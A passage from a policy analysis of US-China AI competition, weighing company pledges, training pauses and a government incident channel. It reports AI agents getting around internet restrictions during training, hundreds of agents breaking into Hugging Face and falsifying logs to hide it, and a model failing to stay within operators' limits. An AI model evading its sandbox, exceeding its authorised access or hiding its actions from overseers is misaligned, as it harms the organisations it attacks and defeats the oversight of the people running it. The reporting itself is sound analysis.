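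The lesson for a rival government is that Anthropic dropped its pledge after 29 months, before it had been tested. An Anthropic board member contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Tying its hands in this way could make a company's promise of restraint credible, but Anthropic gave that up when the promise threatened to become burdensome. The damage to its reputation was too small to prevent the change.

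### What Anthropic still promises

An appendix to the 2026 policy contains two conditional promises to delay. Both cover models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams in fields that affect international security, including AI itself, so they would apply to an intelligence recursion.

Anthropic has promised to delay such a model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, provided it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic would therefore hold back when a rival has most reason to fear domination, but it would be free to proceed if a Chinese project began to catch up. Because OpenAI is close behind, the condition may never be met.

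The second promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that its risks are contained. Anthropic must then match their safety or delay until it can. This gives Chinese companies an unusual opportunity to help bind an American company by providing good evidence of their own safety. At present they publish little such evidence. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, cites a finding that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025.

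Two other parts of the policy could help reassure a rival. Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months, covering any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A government afraid of a recursion most wants to know about this use. However, a recursion could start and finish between two reports, and Anthropic can remove sensitive details from them. The company also suggests that developers in a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. Membership could then reduce the need for the heavy fortification that Hendrycks and Khoja expect to alarm rivals.

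### Refusing the armed forces

In February 2026 Anthropic also refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted access to its AI for military use. The administration labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal staff to stop using its model Claude. Desmarais recounts that by 28 February OpenAI had signed its own deal with the Department of War, and some users boycotted ChatGPT in response.

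This refusal comes closest, of everything the companies did that year, to a costly signal of restraint. Anthropic refused publicly and lost government business, and a company eager to help its country dominate others would have had little reason to refuse. But the government found another supplier almost at once, so a Chinese official could fully believe Anthropic and still conclude that its restraint does not bind Washington.

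### The pauses of 2026

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations. Both paused some training and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

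OpenAI paused again in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training of its most capable models, promising to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its operators' limits in internal tests.

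These pauses show that companies will give up some time and revenue when a model misbehaves. They show much less about whether a company wants to dominate its rivals, because one that did would also pause if it couldn't control its own systems. In the earlier example, the rival held back from sabotage only if it thought an accident was very unlikely, and a pause that follows a model's misbehaviour is poor evidence of that.

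Other governments also had to rely on the companies' statements about the pauses, since satellites cannot show what chips are doing. Outsiders have trouble telling when a pause has ended, too. In November OpenAI announced that METR would examine misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run, which suggests that such training had resumed or soon would.

Shelving a model is easier to see because the product does not go on sale, but the company still has the model and may use it internally. A rival worried about a recursion has more to fear from a powerful model kept inside a laboratory than from one the rival's engineers can buy and test.

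### Calls to slow down together

Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge implies that companies could hold back if they all did so at once. During the summer, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support international efforts to pace automated AI development, but did not specify how. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Anthropic wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible, but neither company adopted a formal pause to start one.

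On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI had begun to help build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents might set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for safety research.

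The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises Amodei's plan. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei also wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, so that a slowdown would not let China overtake it.

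Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers to go public. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, suspected that stricter safety rules would help the leading companies stay ahead, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026).

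The companies' first attempts at cooperation were modest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks, but apparently not a general agreement to slow down, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that OpenAI and Anthropic had also negotiated a binding deal to test each other's commercial models without keeping the data. Two days later, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal had collapsed at the contract stage. If so, two American companies under the same legal system could not agree to test products that each could already buy.

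American competition law is another obstacle. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they based the complaint on the companies' own public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace would need an exemption from the law, while Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. Finance.ua's *Користувачі ChatGPT, Claude, Grok та Gemini подали позов проти розробників ШІ* reports that the plaintiffs accept that safety may require a slowdown but object to replacing each company's responsibility with collective limits. The companies' easiest defence is that they never agreed to restrain themselves, but a rival government would want proof that they had.

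Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption that would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber or biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Even a law meant to help companies cooperate on safety would therefore treat China partly as a common adversary.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, also called SpaceXAI) signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. It covers how companies manage their systems but does not limit how fast they advance or what the government does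 with the results.

In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic was still racing to superintelligence while trying to lead by example on safety, and that this encouraged others to race.

The table compares the main acts by what they cost, what a foreign government could see and how easily the company could reverse them.

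| Act | Cost to the company | Visible from abroad | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 clause | None so far | The text | Already missing from newer principles |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | Work on safeguards, but no pause | The text | Needed only its own board's approval |
| Refusing military access | Government business | The refusal and the punishment | Company could relent; another supplier stepped in |
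| Training pauses | Weeks of some training | Company statements | Training can restart at any time |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Delayed sales | No public release; internal use hidden | Company can release it later |
| Call to slow down | Legal risk | The essay | No binding limit to reverse |
| White House accord | Auditors and staff | The signing, but not necessarily the audits | No legal penalty for leaving |

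### How China responded

Chinese officials criticized Amodei's proposal rather than treating it as reassurance. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering" and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). The state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

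Critics objected mainly to the chip restrictions. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, noted that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while asking Washington to slow China down and widen the American lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety could look like if China were denied the computing power. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese researcher, argued that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". This supports Patell and Guest's point that rivals will assume a close link between American companies and the state, even in a year when the government was punishing one of those companies.

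Some of the criticism left room for cooperation. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that the state newspaper China Daily compared the companies' proposal to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list, but also urged China and the United States to cooperate on risks that neither could manage alone. Shortly before the essay appeared, China's state broadcaster had set conditions for talks. It wanted American rules to bind American companies too, with investigations and third-party audits of developers such as Anthropic.

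The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued that the United States was already close to meeting that condition. Several state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of the most advanced models from 2028. The external auditors in the White House accord also partly meet the condition, but no Chinese official appears to have called the accord reassuring. Chinese AI companies do not seem to have responded publicly to Amodei.

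Public statements may not reflect what Chinese leaders believe, since ministries and state newspapers also write to influence Washington. But American officials gave Chinese leaders little reason to trust a slowdown. On 8 September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Trump then called efforts to make his administration slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead.

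### Claims of a lasting lead

Four months before Amodei's essay, Anthropic argued that the US government could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. It wrote that more computing power would lead to better algorithms and then to "a durable lead in AI itself". It called 2026 the likely "breakaway opportunity for American AI" and cited estimates that, under stricter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

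Anthropic argued that a clear American lead would make AI development safer. If the United States and China were nearly tied, it said, companies would skip precautions and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also said a clear lead would make productive talks with China more likely. The racing models give some support to the claim about precautions, since a leader far ahead of its competitors can take more care, but they leave out sabotage. Anthropic said it hoped for peaceful relations and rejected the idea of a finish line where one side wins for good. A Chinese reader could still see the paper as a plan to keep China behind while AI is "increasingly being used" to build its own successors.

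Claims of a lasting lead could undo the effect of a successful pledge. In the earlier example, a pledge that was just good enough failed once the rival thought a decisive advantage slightly more likely, and such claims could easily change the rival's estimate by that much.

The rival might discount the claims, because companies exaggerate to attract investors and win the policies they want. But Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, seems to take at least the present capabilities seriously. In an essay published the day after Amodei's, he warned that American AI could find software weaknesses on a large scale and threaten China's critical infrastructure. Anthropic quoted a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who responded to its Mythos Preview model by saying that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun".

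## Government pledges and the US-China incident channel

Companies can make promises only about their own restraint, and Chinese officials doubt that such promises bind Washington. The US and Chinese governments have made each other few promises about AI, but in 2015 they made one about hacking, and private security firms could partly monitor compliance.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

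By 2015 American officials had accused China for years of breaking into companies' networks to steal designs and trade secrets. Prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers in 2014, and the Obama administration was preparing sanctions when President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2015. The two presidents announced that neither government would hack to steal intellectual property for its companies' commercial advantage, or knowingly support such theft. They also promised to help with each other's investigations, hold high-level talks twice a year and set up a hotline for disputes about requests for help.

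The promise did not cover ordinary spying, such as the hack shortly before the agreement that took the personnel records of more than 20 million people from a US government agency.

CrowdStrike, an American security firm, reported within a month of the announcement that hackers it linked to the Chinese government were still trying to break into American technology and drug companies, with the first attempt coming the day after the announcement. FireEye, another security firm, reported a more encouraging trend in June 2016. The number of networks being broken into by 72 groups it suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests had fallen from more than 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

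Much of that fall came before the agreement. FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014 and attributed it partly to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure. It also thought the remaining groups had become more selective, so some of their work may have gone unnoticed. The agreement probably reinforced a change already under way.

The agreement had eroded by 2018, during the US-China trade war. That November, Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said publicly that China was well outside its terms. A month later, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long campaign of theft from technology companies, which they said involved China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusation. According to a May 2026 report in the Los Angeles Times, the US government now believes that its cyber negotiations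 with China put American companies at a disadvantage.

The pledge seems to have worked best while the threat of sanctions was fresh, which fits models in which a promise holds only while breaking it would bring serious consequences. A promise not to sabotage AI projects would be harder to monitor, because stolen designs may turn up in a competitor's product, while a sabotaged training run could look like one that failed because of a software fault.

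### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed at their November 2023 meeting in Woodside, California, that their governments should talk about the risks of AI. Officials met in Geneva the following May. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls on chips.

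*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings Institution, 2026) attributes the outcome of the talks to mismatched delegations, as the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that Beijing treated the talks as part of stabilising the whole relationship, whereas Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. Better-matched delegations might have helped, but the chip controls would probably have come up whoever attended.

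The governments agreed in August 2024 to hold a second round of talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024), but it never took place. In November, Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers only the decision to launch, so AI could still help detect an attack or choose targets. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither government made its policy depend on the other's, since each already wanted people in charge. The statement therefore required neither side to give anything up and revealed little about their wider aims.

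The Geneva channel lapsed when the American administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the State Department post that had helped run it disappeared too. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue but found little interest.

Interest returned in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic shared the model with selected organisations so they could repair their systems, but none was Chinese, and it refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Officials in both governments were alarmed, and at a summit in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue.

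On 20 September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York, in talks that excluded export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Four days later Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). After the leaders met, the White House nevertheless announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". The names use "super intelligence" because Trump prefers it as a term for AI in general.

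| Meeting | What the governments announced about AI |
|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | No agreement |
| Lima, November 2024 | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | An intergovernmental dialogue |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | More cooperation on AI; by American accounts, "joint guardrails" and human involvement in major military decisions |

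Most of the evidence for the Shenzhen results is what American officials said afterwards. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not take major military action on its own, but no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced the guardrails at a press conference on 20 November without giving details. The Chinese state news agency's account is compatible with Trump's but vaguer, quoting Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control.

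### Whether the channel is working

The channel was not yet operating in mid-November. The two sides were still relying largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to a Reuters report summarised by the US state-funded broadcaster VOA (2026). Bessent had said the week before that the Shenzhen talks would advance the work, but neither government is known to have announced since then that the channel has opened.

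The two governments have not published what the incident channel is for. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other and probably hire technical staff to run the system. American reporting rules are patchy. Under California's law, for example, companies report to the state rather than the federal government.

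Contact between senior officials can be quick, but it depends on who holds office. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". He has two years left, and his party had just lost both chambers of Congress. Patell and Guest describe a type shift problem, in which a restrained government may give way to an aggressive one. This problem applies to a telephone line as well as to a promise. The Geneva dialogue had already disappeared this way.

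Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend standing talks like those under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, in which American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss encounters at sea. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. But China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China has sometimes refused contact to show displeasure, so a government would be unwise to assume that it will answer.

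The leaders' next chance to settle the details is the G20 summit in Miami. Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that the summit is on 14 and 15 December and that Trump said in a television interview that Xi would attend. Neither government has published an AI agenda for the meeting. Trade is likely to compete for the leaders' attention because the two countries' tariff truce expires on 10 January.

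### An accident that looks like an attack

The main danger the channel addresses is that one country's AI system might break into the other's networks without anyone ordering it to. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the victim could easily mistake this for a deliberate attack and would have little time or information to check.

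OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July shows how this could happen. Nearly 700 agents took part, and they falsified logs to hide their activity. Investigators who found a coordinated intrusion with altered records might reasonably suspect a foreign intelligence service. According to OpenAI, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and the company did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese platform, the American government could not have explained the attack for at least a week, even with a reliable channel to Beijing.

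A notice that an intrusion was accidental can reduce suspicion even if the notice might be false. Suppose Chinese officials find an intrusion by American AI agents and think there is a 60 per cent chance that Washington ordered it. Suppose too that Washington would send a notice after 90 per cent of real accidents, and would send a false one after 30 per cent of deliberate attacks to escape blame. A notice would then lower the officials' estimate to 33 per cent. A notice that arrived before they had found the intrusion should persuade them more, because an attacker would rarely reveal its own attack. If Washington would send such an early notice after only 5 per cent of deliberate attacks, but still after 90 per cent of accidents, the estimate would fall to about 8 per cent.

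Notices need to arrive quickly because officials also draw conclusions when none comes. In the example, the absence of a notice would raise their estimate of the probability of sabotage to 91 per cent. If American companies recognised their own accidents so slowly that Washington could send timely notices for only 45 per cent of them, a notice would lower the estimate only to 50 per cent, though the absence of one would also raise it less. Requiring companies to report quickly to their own governments may therefore do more to make the channel useful than the communication line itself.

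Experts disagree about which incidents should trigger a notice through the channel. Triolo suggests including any case in which an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer notices and reveal less, but it might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

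Notices would also reveal some secrets. A useful notice might describe the software flaw that the agents exploited, which the receiving government could then exploit too. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if the two sides can protect sensitive information. The risk to facilities looks small, since a government could report an escaped agent without identifying the data centre it ran in.

The channel could do less about preventive sabotage. It would help when a government mistakes an accident for the start of a war, but a government that fears a rival's success would still fear it after learning that an intrusion was unintended. Frequent notices might even persuade it that the rival developer was losing control of its systems. A saboteur could also damage a rival's project with AI agents and then use the channel to report the damage as an accident.

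### What the talks leave out

No public account of the talks up to early December 2026 mentions advance notice of training runs, declarations of chips or foreign observers at data centres. Nor does any mention a promise not to sabotage the other side's AI projects, like the one India and Pakistan made for nuclear sites, or a promise not to seek a decisive strategic advantage. The officials may have discussed more in private, and Trump's "joint guardrails" could in principle include almost anything. But Bessent's description of the dialogue before Shenzhen, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), covered only alerts, methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command.

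The two understandings about human control don't fill the gap. They rule out a machine starting a war by itself, but a president could order an AI-enabled first strike and still comply fully, because a human would have made the decision.

On the day that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, they joined Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in declaring that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) says the three also agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks. The quoted sentence states that seeking victory would be futile, though it doesn't limit any weapon. The leaders have said nothing similar about AI.

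### Statements about winning

Trump has said nearly the opposite. At the press conference where he announced the guardrails, he told reporters that the United States was leading and China was second, and added, "Whoever wins SI wins." Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, took the words from CBS News, and Frudd (2026) reported the same sentence in The Epoch Times, which strongly opposes the Chinese government. Two outlets with such different sympathies are unlikely to have made the same mistake.

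The remark fits longstanding policy. The administration called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race* and opened it by calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In an interview on the same day as Trump's press conference, Bessent said of the race, "We must stay ahead." He said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

The US chip controls are a more credible signal than statements about winning, because American companies lose sales as a result, but they signal a wish to keep China behind. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres outside China. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil,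 exempts companies based in the United States, and took effect on the day the two presidents met. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

Other American steps that month had a similar effect. Ten countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and India, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains from theft and smuggling, and a Chinese spokeswoman objected to "closed, exclusive groupings". Trump said he would let China buy only older chips and would stop American companies from building data centres abroad. But American companies can still sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China under licence, and Trump suggested that the more powerful Blackwell chips might follow in two or three years.

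China also wants to lead in AI, and a 2017 national plan set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many American specialists think Beijing means something different by leading. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that the United States focuses on AGI, while China focuses on spreading AI through its economy and sees several races instead of one. Sullivan agreed, but Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubted that China's different focus was a choice, because leading Chinese developers say they lack the computing power to keep up.

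If Kennedy is right, Chinese leaders may think a decisive strategic advantage is unlikely, and modest reassurance could be enough to prevent sabotage. If Remler is right, they may fear such an advantage but see no way to get it first. A promise not to exploit it would then matter a great deal, but the talks do not include one. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described American officials' worry that China's emphasis on applications is cover for "an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". Without declared compute or observers, Beijing has no easy way to show that no such program exists.

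### Modest plans and the fear of a trap

Most specialists advise the two governments to set modest goals. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. Officials and scientists from both countries would meet to share warnings and ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control.

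Sheehan thinks the meetings could make each government more confident that the other understands the risks, though he doesn't expect them to create trust in its intentions. He reasons that officials who have thought seriously about a risk can usually explain what they are doing about it, which officials who are bluffing often can't do. Without that evidence, he argues, each government will assume the other is racing recklessly.

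This is one of the few proposals in which talk alone is informative, because fluent answers to technical questions are hard to fake at short notice. But it is relevant only to the fear of accidents, not to the fear of domination.

The exchange would also have to avoid giving away secrets. Sheehan admits that learning how to test for an ability can be close to learning how to build it. He suggests sharing a technique if it would make a model, say, 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. Negotiators would struggle to estimate those numbers. Sheehan would fall back on general discussion where the risk is too high.

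MacCarthy and Schonander also reject bargaining. They want regular contact between technical experts, without a treaty, shared norms or a trade of chips for safety, and would postpone red lines until the two sides had built a minimum of trust. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, would go further and seek agreements that limit China's AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly. But he said after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support.

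Xiao's proposals overlap with Sheehan's but give more attention to crises. She suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, because the people who understand the most advanced systems work in companies and universities, while officials have the authority to act. She would add a joint technical working group and voluntary lists of AI-enabled cyber operations that both sides consider unacceptable. If those lists covered attacks on data centres, they would come close to a promise not to sabotage, though she does not propose that. She also criticises Beijing for not saying publicly what it wants from the dialogue.

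She advised against imposing new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks. The November chip rule appeared three days before a round of talks.

Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials see any American proposal for limits as "a trap", and this sequence feeds that suspicion. Chinese critics of Amodei's essay had made a similar complaint, and McGuire's unequal limits would seem to confirm it. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, put it more mildly to Global Times, saying that Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent's account, in which the race and the safety dialogue are unrelated, is close to Cui's.

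American officials also fear a trap. Remler warned them to be clear-eyed, and the Los Angeles Times described a pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by saying it is behind, citing the 2015 cyber negotiations as an example. Keeping export controls out of the talks protects the dialogue from both sides' suspicions for a time. It also removes the subject that the Chinese delegation most wanted to discuss in Geneva, and on which an American concession would be a large enough sacrifice to be credible.
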